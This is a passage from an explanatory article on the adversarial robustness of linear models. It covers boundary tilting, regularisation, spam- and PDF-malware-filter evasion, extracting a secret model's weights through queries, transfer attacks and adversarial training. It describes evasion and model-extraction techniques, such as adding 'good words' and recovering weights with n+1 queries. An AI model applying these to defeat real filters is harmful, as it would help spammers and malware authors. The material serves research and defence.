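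They rescaled the pixels this way, chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, and converted the weights back to the original pixels. The test error was 1.2%, slightly better than without rescaling, but the angle was 0.95 of a right angle. A few pixels at the edge of the image dominated the weights, so an attacker could change the prediction without altering the digit itself.

Whitening had an even larger effect. It replaces the pixels with uncorrelated combinations of them, then rescales each combination to the same variance. Some combinations should have had no variance, but rounding errors had left them with a tiny amount, which whitening magnified. The test error was 1.5%, and the angle rounded to 1.00. One corner of the image dominated the weights, and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to fool the model.

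The smallest change an 8-bit image can store is 1/255, which is more than 10¹⁵ times larger than that, so a single brightness step in that corner would outweigh everything else in the image. Unlike the other classifiers, this one would fail under random noise too. Tanay and Griffin point out that a simple way to prevent this is to set a minimum variance below which a direction isn't rescaled.

The table lists the angles from these experiments. The last column is the cosine of each angle, which gives the average distance to the boundary as a fraction of the largest possible average distance.

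| Support vector machine | Angle, as a fraction of a right angle | Share of the largest average distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-images, 5% random, regularised | 0.032 | 99.9% |
| Half-images, 5% random, not regularised | 0.97 | 4.7% |
| 3s and 7s, strongest regularisation | 0.048 | 99.7% |
| 3s and 7s, weakest regularisation | 0.92 | 12.5% |
| 3s and 7s, pixels rescaled | 0.95 | 7.8% |
| 3s and 7s, whitened | 1.00 | under 1% |

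The two models trained on prepared data are among the most accurate on 3s and 7s and also the easiest to fool. Most people choose the regularisation by test accuracy, which does not show how easily a model can be fooled.

### Random boundaries lie close to everything

Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, considered the start of training, when the weights are random. If a point's n inputs are all 1, and a boundary through the origin has weights of 1 or −1 chosen by coin toss, the distance between them is the absolute value of the weights' sum, divided by √n. That absolute value typically grows in proportion to √n, so the distance stays at about 0.8 however many inputs there are. The best boundary through the origin has equal weights and is √n from the point, which is 28 for 784 inputs.

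A random weight vector with 784 entries is typically at about 88 degrees to any given line, including the one between the class means. Training therefore starts with a boundary that is almost as badly tilted as possible. Megyeri and colleagues suspected that the most robust boundary is hard to find because it is so unusual among possible boundaries.

This is the same geometric fact that makes random noise harmless, with the roles of the weights and the perturbation swapped. It doesn't by itself show that trained classifiers are fragile, because a random boundary classifies no better than chance and training has to rotate it a long way.

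The experiments used logistic regressions trained on images of 3s and 7s at four sizes, from 10 by 10 to 36 by 36 pixels, with penalties from zero upwards. As the penalty grew, the average distance to the boundary kept increasing, while accuracy tended to fall. A penalty chosen for accuracy gave a rather poor average distance.

Megyeri and colleagues tested digit images of different sizes, increasing the penalty in proportion to the number of pixels and dividing each distance by √n to make the sizes comparable. With these adjustments, the results were almost the same at every size, much as in the experiment with enlarged digits, and the penalty made far more difference than the number of inputs. This offers little support for their conclusion that robustness is inherently very low in very high dimensions.

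They also tracked the models during training. Accuracy levelled off well before the distance to the boundary did, so stopping as soon as accuracy looks stable may leave a model needlessly fragile. But training longer doesn't always help. Without a penalty, the average distance on the digits rose to a peak and then fell as the weights kept growing, as one would expect if large weights let a few difficult digits dominate training.

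The artificial data used for comparison came from two round clouds of points with equal spread. For such data, the nearest-centroid boundary is both the most accurate and the most robust, and the models came close to the best value of both in almost every case. The exceptions had weak penalties and many inputs, where the loss was so flat that the training method struggled to find the best boundary.

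### How well the explanation has held up

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of the field, presents boundary tilting as a hypothesis about adversarial examples in general, opposed to the linear hypothesis. For linear models, the geometry can be proved, but experiments have to determine how much of the observed fragility comes from tilting that regularisation can prevent.

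Galloway and colleagues ran the most direct test by repeating the 3s and 7s experiment. They set the starting weights of a logistic regression to the average 3 minus the average 7, then trained it with an ℓ2 penalty. At the same budget of 0.25, the error rate under attack fell from 99% to 59%, but the error rate on clean digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. Without any training, the starting weights were about as robust but misclassified 5.2% of clean digits.

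Tanay co-wrote the paper, so this wasn't an independent check of his idea. Megyeri and colleagues, who had no such connection, found that regularisation had the same effect on logistic regression, although they measured distances rather than error rates under attack.

Stronger regularisation cut the error rate under attack from 99% to 59%, but the model was still easy to fool, even with weights close to the most robust ℓ2 direction. Tanay and Griffin had expected some vulnerability to remain. They attributed it to linear models being unable to represent the features that people use to tell digits apart.

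The remaining errors are also harder to interpret. When Galloway and colleagues printed digits altered within the same budget, they could see an average 3 through the 7s and an average 7 through the 3s, and they judged the images ambiguous even for people. Their model still classified those digits correctly. But if people can no longer read some digits after a change of 0.25, part of the original argument for that budget fails, and it is less clear that all of the 59% are mistakes.

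The angle also describes robustness only in the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the distance to the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. Repeating the derivation with this distance shows that the average distance can't exceed half the largest difference between the class means at any single pixel. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the average is therefore at most 0.5 for any linear classifier and any balanced pair of classes. The half-image classifier reaches this limit because its class means differ by 1 at every pixel it uses.

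For most data, putting all the weight on the one pixel where the means differ most maximises the average ℓ∞ distance, but it would make a very inaccurate classifier of digits. Galloway and colleagues saw a milder conflict between the norms when they trained from random weights. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the error rate was 43% with an ℓ1 penalty, which directly limits the sum of the absolute weights, and 64% with an ℓ2 penalty. Both models misclassified about 4% of clean digits. Making the ℓ1 penalty about ten times stronger lowered the error under attack to 25%, but they doubted that a model tuned so closely to one kind of attack would resist others.

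## Can linear models be exploited in practice, even when their weights are secret?

By 2004, spammers had learned to get past linear spam filters by padding their messages with words common in legitimate mail and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, *Adversarial Classification*, 2004). Keeping a filter's weights secret makes such attacks harder but doesn't prevent them, because an attacker can often work out enough about the weights by sending test messages or training a similar filter.

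### A budget that counts changes

When a spam filter's inputs record only whether each word occurs, an attacker can only add or remove whole words, and each change shifts the score by that word's full weight. If every change counts equally, the attacker's limit is a number of changes, k, and the best attack makes the k permitted changes that lower the score most.

This is the earlier ℓ1 attack, except that the attacker can add each word only once and must then move on to the next best word.

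Attackers can't change everything, because an advertisement has to name its product and a malicious program has to keep working. These limits often rule out deletions but allow additions. For example, Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker can add instructions that never run to a program. A spammer who can only add words can't exploit the large positive weights on typical spam words, so the attack depends on the words that count most strongly as evidence of legitimate mail.

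When changes carry different penalties, finding the successful combination with the lowest total penalty is a version of the knapsack problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Dalvi and colleagues avoided this difficulty by rounding each word's effect on the score to a whole number of small steps. Their program then took about half a second per email in its slowest setting.

A spammer also has no reason to make the smallest change that works, because recipients may notice the odd extra words and still read the advertisement. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. A message that only just crosses the boundary is easy to stop by adjusting the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to get as far past the boundary as possible.

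### Attacks on spam filters

Dalvi and colleagues attacked a naive Bayes spam filter, which gives each word a weight based on how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. Like logistic regression, it is a linear classifier, but its weights come from counting words instead of minimising a loss.

Their main dataset had 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated attacker knew everything about the filter. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through, both for the ordinary filter and for one that Dalvi and colleagues designed to anticipate the attack.

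| What the attacker may do | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that anticipates the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words with up to 200 characters in total | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The second filter checks whether a message that looks innocent could be spam that the attacker has altered. It did well partly because its design used knowledge of the attacker's costs and strategy, while the attacker didn't know that the filter had changed.

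When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the filter's performance alternated between two levels instead of settling. The filter learned to treat words that spammers used heavily as signs of spam. The spammers then dropped those words, which made the words look legitimate again.

#### What if the attacker can't see the filter?

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who don't know the filter's weights. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter (often called a maximum entropy model in text research) on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users. The filters had almost 290,000 inputs. Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, though they thought some of this 10% was spam that users had mislabelled.

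They then counted how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through:

| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, logistic regression | Test messages sent to the logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses from public collections of text | 112 | 149 | 0 |
| Uses the first helpful words that testing finds | 59 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Uses the best words that testing finds | 29 | 9 | 68,987 |

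The guesses in the first row are words common in ordinary English but rare in spam. Simpler guesses did much worse. An attacker who added the most common English words needed between 845 and 2,110 of them, depending on the filter and the source of the word list. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

The logistic regression filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, missing 31% less spam. But it was easier to evade once the spammer could send test messages, because it relied more heavily on particular words. The word that most strongly indicated legitimate mail supplied 63% of the score change needed to get a typical blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

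Lowd and Meek attacked spam filters that they had trained themselves on a large amount of real mail. When a spammer could add up to 100 words from a list found by testing, over 99% of the spam that the logistic regression filter had been blocking got through. This shows that a filter can be very fragile even when it is trained on that much real mail, but it doesn't show how well a live mail service would have resisted the attack.

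Retraining the filter on the altered messages restored almost all of its performance. But the spammer in this test kept using the same word list, so retraining only had to counter a known attack. Lowd and Meek assumed that a provider could retrain its filter faster than spammers could find new words.

### Malicious PDF files

The same weakness appeared in a detector for malicious PDF files. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files. Each input was the number of times one of about 100 keywords appeared in the file's structure. They only let the attacker increase these counts, because adding an object to a PDF is simple but removing one can easily break the file.

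One test used a linear support vector machine with its threshold set to flag 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker who knew the weights could almost always evade it with 5 to 10 additions to a malicious file. Changing the regularisation strength made no difference.

Since the inputs are keyword counts, the attacker can add the same keyword repeatedly. The best attack adds the keyword whose weight helps the attacker most until its count reaches the detector's maximum of 100, then moves on to the next. Ten additions therefore usually all go to one keyword. In most cases it was the same keyword, which was found mainly in legitimate files and had no bearing on whether the file was dangerous.

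### Spreading the weight more evenly

An obvious defence is to make the filter rely less on a few inputs. Suppose a spam message has a score of 3, and the spammer can add any of five words. One filter gives these words weights of −2, −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and another gives each of them a weight of −1. The spammer needs two words to get past the first filter and four to get past the second.

The absolute weights add up to 5 in both filters, so the two would be equally vulnerable if the attacker could instead change all five inputs slightly, under an ℓ∞ budget. Spreading the weight helps only when the attacker has to make a few large changes.

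For an ℓ1 budget, the dual norm of the weights is the largest absolute weight, which is another reason for a defender to limit the largest weight. An ℓ1 penalty reduced errors under the ℓ∞ attack on handwritten digits, but it may be a poor choice here because it tends to leave a few large weights while setting many others to zero.

According to Biggio and Roli, researchers were already trying to even out the weights of spam filters before 2010, using rules of thumb. Biggio and Roli's group later used theory to derive a form of regularisation for this purpose. They report that it worked significantly better than the earlier methods in spam and malware detection.

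When Lowd and Meek retrained their logistic regression filter with stronger ℓ2 regularisation, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected that even stronger regularisation would make it more robust, but also less accurate on ordinary mail.

A filter with evenly spread weights has to treat strong and weak evidence more alike, so it probably loses some accuracy. The comparison between the two filters is consistent with this. Under the strongest attack, spammers had to add 29 words to get past naive Bayes, compared with 9 for the other filter, but naive Bayes missed about 45% more spam when nobody was attacking. The filters also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evenly spread weights on accuracy.

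### How an attacker can recover the weights

How quickly an attacker can learn a secret model depends on what the model returns. Li and colleagues distinguish between a "soft-label" setting, where the attacker sees the model's scores, and a "hard-label" setting, where the attacker sees only the predicted class.

If a linear model returns exact scores and accepts any input, an attacker can easily recover its weights. Setting every feature to zero returns the constant b. Setting one feature to 1 and the rest to zero returns b plus that feature's weight. Recovering the weights of a model with n features therefore takes n + 1 queries.

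Logistic regression is just as easy if it returns exact probabilities, because the attacker can convert them back to log-odds. In the two-input model from earlier, with weights (2, −3) and b = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Input | Probability returned | Score, ln(p/(1 − p)) | What it reveals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | b = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.953 | 3 | first weight = 3 − 1 = 2 |
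| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | second weight = −2 − 1 = −3 |

Rounding the probabilities gives limited protection, because an attacker can still get precise information by choosing inputs near the decision boundary. If the model rounds to the nearest percentage point, a reported probability of 50% means that the score is within 0.02 of zero, while 99% could mean any score from about 4.2 to 5.3.

The same argument applies to linear regression. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked whether someone could reverse-engineer a pricing formula, such as the one for car insurance. If the price were a linear function of *n* details about the customer, *n* + 1 quotes would be enough to recover the formula, provided the customer could vary those details freely.

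#### When the model only returns a label

A single yes or no reveals much less than a score, but an attacker can still measure the weights by finding where the answer changes. Starting from the input (1, 0.9), the two-input model's answer changes if the attacker either lowers the first input by 0.15 or raises the second by 0.1. The second weight must therefore be 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 times as large as the first, with the opposite sign.

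The attacker can find each distance in only a few queries by repeatedly halving the range in which the boundary must lie. Ten halvings narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000. Lowd and Meek proved that this approach recovers all the weights of a linear classifier with continuous inputs, to any chosen accuracy, and that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

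An attacker can't learn the overall size of the weights from the labels, but doesn't need it to flip a label.

Inputs that can only be 0 or 1 make this harder, because the attacker can't change an input gradually until the label changes. The attacker can learn about a word's weight only from a message whose score is so close to the boundary that adding the word changes the label. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether such a message exists is NP-complete, so probably no method for deciding it is always fast.

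But a spammer doesn't need to know every weight. If all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's method is guaranteed to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes, still in polynomially many queries. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended their results to a broader family of classifiers without needing to reconstruct the decision boundary.

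On the Hotmail data, the method did better than its guarantee. In one test, Lowd and Meek let the attacker change any of 1,000 common English words to get a message past the logistic regression. A typical successful run made 12 changes, about 11% more than the minimum, and used about 10,000 queries. The worst run made 50% more changes than the minimum.

Across all of Lowd and Meek's tests on logistic regression, 27.6% of runs failed at the start because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the filter's decision. They left these runs out of the averages. They thought a real spammer could usually avoid this problem by changing the subject line or starting with a different pair of messages.

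#### What secrecy is worth

Secrecy does make an attack harder, because the attacker has to send test messages to the filter. In their study of good words, Lowd and Meek suggested that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable if it got 10 million spam messages delivered. For a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 might be too many. A provider that limits or detects test messages could therefore make some attacks unprofitable.

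They were less optimistic about giving deliberately unreliable answers. If the filter gives the wrong answer at random, a spammer can repeat the test and take the majority answer. Making more mistakes near the decision boundary could even help the attacker by showing where the boundary is.

### Attacks computed on a different model

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model on similar data and computing an attack against it, as long as the attack transfers to the real model.

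For linear models, the geometry is simple. Suppose the substitute has weight vector v and the target has weight vector w. The best ℓ2 attack on the substitute points along v, so it moves the target's score by

ε × (length of w) × (cosine of the angle between v and w)

The cosine is the fraction of the maximum damage that remains after the transfer. At an angle of 20 degrees the attack keeps 94% of its effect, and at 60 degrees it keeps half, so the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large to move the score as far.

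Models trained on similar data often have similar weights, so attacks tend to transfer between them. Biggio and colleagues tested this on their PDF detectors, giving the attacker only 100 files and the target's decision on each. Attacks computed on a substitute model trained with this data worked almost as often as those computed with full knowledge of the target. Training the substitute on the files' true labels instead of the target's decisions gave similar results, so the attacker barely needed access to the target.

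But two models can make almost the same predictions and still have very different weights. The two thermometer models from earlier, with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (50, −49), agree closely on ordinary readings, but the angle between their weight vectors is about 89 degrees, so the worst attack on the second model fails to transfer to the first.

A target can be vulnerable even if an attack fails to transfer to it. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov, whose strongest attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the detector's nonlinearity protected it, but Biggio and Roli argue that the attack was designed for linear classifiers. Attacks designed for nonlinear detectors soon succeeded, and *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey, credits Biggio and colleagues with the first demonstration.

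#### How far past the boundary to go

The smallest change that fools a substitute model moves the input exactly to that model's decision boundary. The target's boundary will be in a slightly different place, so the attacker should move the input further. Gubri (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*, worked out how much further the input must move to fool the target with a chosen probability.

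Gubri assumed that the attacker knows how the defender trains the logistic regression but doesn't have the training data. Different training sets would give slightly different weights. With enough data, the weights are approximately normally distributed, and standard statistical formulas give their variances and covariances. The model's score on a given input is then approximately normal too.

Let z be the substitute's score for the original input, and assume that the substitute classifies it correctly. The attacker takes the smallest change that reaches the substitute's boundary and multiplies it by λ. The substitute's score becomes (1 − λ)z, and the required λ satisfies

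(λ − 1)|z| = q × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the target's score at the changed input, and q is the standard normal quantile for the desired chance of success, which is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%. Since s depends on λ, Gubri squares the equation and solves a quadratic.

With λ = 1, the attack has a 50% chance of success, because the target's boundary is as likely to be beyond the changed input as in front of it. If z is 3 and s is 1, a 95% chance requires λ to be about 1.55, which means a 55% larger change. When the weights are very uncertain, s grows almost as fast as the change does, and some success rates may be impossible to achieve with a change of any size.

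Gubri tried the formula on a public spam dataset, fitting the logistic regression in three ways. All three models were between 92.6% and 92.8% accurate on new messages. But for one message, the λ for a 95% chance of success was 12.1 with one unregularised method, 1.33 with another and 1.28 with an ℓ2 penalty.

The main cause was a single input, whose weight was −48 under the first method and −3 under the second. It may be a word that appears almost only in legitimate mail, whose weight keeps growing as training continues. The values of λ show that an attacker may have to know how the defender fitted the model, even when it is a plain logistic regression. The first model doesn't necessarily need a change nine times as large, though, because each λ multiplies the smallest change for a different model.

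The same message shows why an attacker can't rely on the substitute's confidence. Under the second method, the substitute gave the changed message a 1% probability of being spam, but the estimated chance of fooling the target was 95%, not 99%. Under the first method, the substitute's spam probability had to fall to about 10⁻⁷⁶ for the same 95% chance.

Gubri also found that strong regularisation tends to help the attacker, because it makes the weights vary less between training sets. This is compatible with the finding that regularised models are harder to fool, since regularisation can make the smallest successful change both larger and easier to predict.

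The method treats the substitute's weights as the centre of the distribution, which is accurate only if the attacker has a very large dataset from the same source as the defender's. Gubri reports the values of λ that the formula recommends, but not how often the resulting changes fooled separately trained models. A second test, on photographs of cats and dogs, used a classifier that was right only 58% of the time on new images, so it is weak evidence about attacks on useful models.

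### What counts as small in a table of records?

Loan applications and card transactions mix inputs with different units, such as income, age and number of accounts, so a single limit ε on the change to each input would make little sense. For example, the same ε would allow a change in income 1,000 times larger if income were measured in thousands instead of single units.

Lowd and Meek instead measure the size of a change by its total cost to the attacker, where each input i has a cost a_i per unit of change. In card fraud, for example, skipping some purchases may lower the risk of detection, but it also lowers the fraudster's profit.

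With costs of this kind and inputs that can vary freely, the cheapest attack changes only the input with the largest ratio |w_i|/a_i. This is the earlier ℓ1 result, adjusted for costs. Suppose a lender's logistic regression rejects an applicant whose score is −1 and would approve any score above zero:

| Input | Weight per unit | Cost per unit | Score gained per unit of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
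| Monthly income, in thousands | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Number of credit cards | −0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Age, in years | 0.03 | can't be changed | 0 |

Income has the largest weight, but cancelling cards is the cheapest way to raise the score. Cancelling three cards costs 3 and raises the score to 0.2, whereas raising it to zero through income alone would cost 10.

Real records impose further limits. The number of cards can't fall below zero, and some inputs depend on each other. If the model also uses the ratio of debt to income, for instance, an applicant can't change the stated income without changing that ratio.

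A change that is easy to make may also change the correct answer. If cancelling the cards makes the applicant less likely to default, the lender may be right to approve the loan.

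## Does adversarial training protect a linear model?

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst permitted perturbation of each training example instead of the original example. This makes a linear model much harder to fool with that kind of perturbation, but an ordinary penalty on the weights often gives a similar result. With either method, the arrangement of the data limits how far a flat boundary can be from the examples.

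### Training without computing any attacks

Let y be 1 for positive examples and −1 (instead of 0, as before) for negative ones. The signed score y(w·x + b) is then positive when the model classifies an example correctly, and the logistic loss on an example is ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))).

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the signed score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss always rises as the signed score falls, so the change that does most harm to the score also does most harm to the loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

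ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

For another type of budget, the matching dual norm replaces ‖w‖₁.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this objective in 2014, but Galloway and colleagues pointed out an error in the printed formula. The formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, so for negative examples larger weights would appear to help against the attacker. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, proved the correct version for a wide class of convex losses. With any such loss, the worst perturbation moves the score up or down as far as the budget allows.

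The objective is convex in w and b, so any local minimum is a global one. The signed score is linear in w and b, ‖w‖₁ is convex, and ln(1 + e^u) is convex and increasing in u. The loss on each example is therefore convex, and so is the average.

Adversarial training is much harder for a deep network than for a linear model. Training a deep network this way alternates between searching for a damaging perturbation of each example and adjusting the weights to withstand it, and the search may miss the worst perturbation. For a linear model, the formula for the adversarial loss already accounts for the worst perturbation, so training doesn't require computing perturbed images.

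### A penalty that can fade

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles an ordinary ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss for some chosen strength λ. But Goodfellow and colleagues explained that adversarial training puts the term inside the loss function, where its effect can disappear.

For example, in the two-input model with weights (2, −3), the absolute weights sum to 5. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can therefore lower the signed score by 0.5. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 instead adds 0.5 to the loss.

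| Signed score | Ordinary loss | Loss after the worst perturbation | Added by the perturbation | Added by an ordinary ℓ1 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.798 | 0.244 | 0.5 |
| −4 | 4.018 | 4.511 | 0.493 | 0.5 |

The perturbation adds almost nothing to the loss when the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, but it adds nearly as much as the ordinary penalty when the model gets the example badly wrong.

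Whether the term fades in the long run depends on how far the examples are from the boundary. The signed score equals ‖w‖*d, where d is again the example's signed distance to the boundary, now measured in the attacker's norm. After the worst perturbation it is

‖w‖*(d − ε)

Galloway and colleagues used the ℓ2 version of this formula to describe adversarial training as acting like ordinary training on data in which every example has been shifted by ε towards the wrong class.

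The earlier model has one input and no constant, and is trained on a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1. With ε = 0.5, the adversarial loss on each example is ln(1 + e^(−0.5w)) for positive w. This loss keeps falling as w increases, so the weight grows without limit, as it does in ordinary training. Ordinary training with an ℓ1 penalty of λ = 0.1 stops the weight at ln 9, about 2.2. With ε = 1.5, the attacker can push both examples across the boundary, so the best weight under adversarial training is zero.

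Adversarial training alone therefore doesn't keep the model's confidence moderate. If some boundary is more than ε from every training example, the probabilities still approach 0 and 1.

### Adversarial training against weight decay

The early evidence for preferring adversarial training to weight decay came from a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues got good results on MNIST by training with ε = 0.25, whereas an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on its training data. Galloway and colleagues objected that this was a single result and that nobody had reported testing weight decay on the logistic regression for 3s and 7s, so they ran that comparison.

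Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 gave a model that misclassified about 4% of clean digits and about 29% under an attack of the same size. At similar accuracy on clean digits, the lowest error rates under attack with the penalties described earlier were 43% (ℓ1) and 59% (ℓ2). Given enough steps, adversarial training always reached the same solution, whatever the starting weights and with or without a mild ℓ2 penalty, as expected for a convex objective.

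Only the strongest ℓ1 penalty did better, at 25%. This can happen because adversarial training minimises the average loss rather than the number of errors.

Galloway and colleagues also found that the penalty didn't fade as Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested it might. The two accounts are compatible because the penalty fades only for digits that are well over ε from the boundary, and the final model didn't put about 29% of the test digits even ε away. Goodfellow and colleagues had also warned that if a model is too simple to fit its data, adversarial training just makes the fit worse.

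#### Protection against one attack only

The adversarially trained model relied heavily on a few pixels. Galloway and colleagues exploited this by setting the pixels with the largest positive and negative weights to white. Changing about 20 pixels made the model no better than chance. A model with no defence withstood this attack but failed against the fast gradient sign method, and a model with ℓ2 weight decay held up reasonably well against both.

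Training against ℓ∞ perturbations limits the sum of the absolute weights, which still allows a few large ones. An attacker can exploit those weights by making large changes to a few input features, as happened with the spam filters.

Galloway and colleagues concluded that weight decay is the sounder method. Their conclusion is a good reason to prefer weight decay when the attack is unknown, but adversarial training did better than ℓ2 weight decay against the attack it was designed for.

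#### When the budget is too large

With ε = 0.5, adversarial training failed altogether. Galloway and colleagues attributed this to instability, because a shift of that size puts all the data on the wrong side of the boundary. They suggested reducing ε during training, or choosing a separate ε for each image based on its distance from its class mean.

A simpler explanation comes from differentiating the convex objective at w = 0, which shows that zero weights are optimal once ε reaches half the largest difference between the class means at any single pixel. This threshold is the same as the earlier limit on the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary, and it can't exceed 0.5. So at ε = 0.5, the best linear model gives every digit the same probability, whatever the image. No other classifier could do better than guessing either, because an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn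 every image the same uniform grey.

### Linear regression and the lasso

For linear regression, adversarial training minimises the average worst-case squared error, (|e| + ε‖w‖*)², where e is the error on the original input. This average equals the ordinary mean squared error plus two terms that penalise ‖w‖*, one of which is also proportional to the mean absolute error.

Under an ℓ∞ budget, ‖w‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. Lasso regression penalises the same sum with a fixed strength λ, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Under an ℓ2 budget, ‖w‖* is the length of the weight vector, and the nearest standard method is ridge regression.

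Unlike the penalties in lasso and ridge regression, the penalty in adversarial training weakens as the fit improves. Ribeiro and colleagues identified conditions under which the average error stays constant. Suppose that every true value is positive, every input averages zero over the training set, the model has no constant term, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its true value. No error is then negative, and the average error equals the average true value whatever the weights are. In this case, ℓ∞ adversarial training gives a lasso solution for some λ, and ℓ2 adversarial training gives a ridge solution. If the inputs are instead symmetric around zero, the match is only approximate but doesn't need the other conditions.

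The lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training produced almost indistinguishable weights when fitted to the records of 442 diabetes patients, with ten measurements each.

#### When weights become exactly zero

Giving an input a small weight w_i lets an ℓ∞ attacker shift the prediction by a further ε|w_i|. It also improves the fit by an amount proportional to |w_i|. If the input is only weakly related to the remaining error, the attack adds more loss than the better fit removes, so the best weight is exactly zero.

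Under an ℓ2 budget, the weights can only reach zero together, because a very small extra weight barely changes the length of the vector as long as other weights are non-zero. In their 2022 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues saw this on the diabetes data, where all the weights from ℓ2 adversarial training dropped to zero at an ε of about 0.3, while ridge regression shrank them gradually.

The 2023 paper gives the exact value of ε at which every weight becomes zero. For an ℓ∞ budget, one multiplies each input feature by the true value and adds up that feature's products over the training set. The threshold is the largest of these sums in absolute value, divided by the sum of the absolute true values.

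#### Choosing ε without knowing the noise

The lasso's best λ depends on how noisy the true values are, which is usually unknown. Adversarial training adjusts automatically, because noisier data produce a larger average error and so a stronger penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound for ℓ∞ adversarial training in which the required ε doesn't depend on the size of the noise.

This suggests a default budget just large enough to set every weight to zero when the values being predicted are random noise. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) tested this default on genetic data from 504 lines of wheat in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. A model trained with this default explained 35% of the variation in a plant trait, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out data). The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost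 completely.

A variant called the square-root lasso, which replaces the mean squared error with its square root, also works without knowledge of the noise level. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved that it too protects against an adversary, a result that Ribeiro and colleagues restate. That adversary has a separate budget for each measured variable, such as blood pressure, and spreads it over all the patients. In adversarial training, the adversary instead has a separate budget for each patient and spreads it over the variables.

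### When the model fits the training data exactly

Ridge regression fits its training data exactly only as λ approaches zero. Adversarial training can fit the data exactly with a budget well above zero, and it switches to an exact fit abruptly as the budget shrinks.

In a regression with one weight, no constant and a single training example (x = 1, with a true value of 2), the worst error for a weight w between 0 and 2 is 2 − w + εw, or 2 − (1 − ε)w. If ε is below 1, the best weight is 2, which fits the example exactly, but if ε is above 1, it is 0. Ridge regression gives a weight of 2/(1 + λ), which falls smoothly from 2 toward 0 as λ grows.

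Ribeiro and colleagues proved a general version for models with more inputs than training examples, assuming that an exact fit is possible for any set of true values. Adversarial training then fits the data exactly if and only if ε is at most

1/(n × a)

Here n is the number of training examples. The smallest ‖w‖* among all w that fit the data exactly depends on each example's true value, and a is the largest rate at which it changes as any one of those values changes.

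If the model misses one true value by a small amount, its error on that example rises, but ‖w‖* can shrink by up to a times that amount, which reduces the damage from attacks on all n examples. Below the threshold, this reduction never makes up for the added error.

In a simulation with 60 training examples and 200 inputs, the training error dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted value of ε. The predicted threshold also held in four other settings, including the wheat data. On the wheat data with 1,000 genetic inputs, well-tuned ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso both predicted much better than the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. With more inputs, the three methods predicted about equally well.

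#### A small budget may change nothing

Any ε below the threshold gives the same weights. Under an ℓ2 budget, these are the minimum-length weights that fit the data exactly. Hao and Zhang found this solution to be fragile when the data are noisy, and training with a budget below the threshold makes it no more robust.

Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the result more favourably. An exact fit with minimum-norm weights is already the product of adversarial training, and in their experiments the threshold grew relative to the typical size of the inputs as more inputs were added. They also use the threshold and the training error under attack to bound how much an attack can raise the root-mean-square error on new data. But with an exact fit, that training error is proportional to the threshold, so the threshold cancels out. The bound is then the attacker's budget times ‖w‖*, the familiar limit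 on how far the prediction can move, so a high threshold is reassuring only if the weights are also small.

### What unlimited data would give

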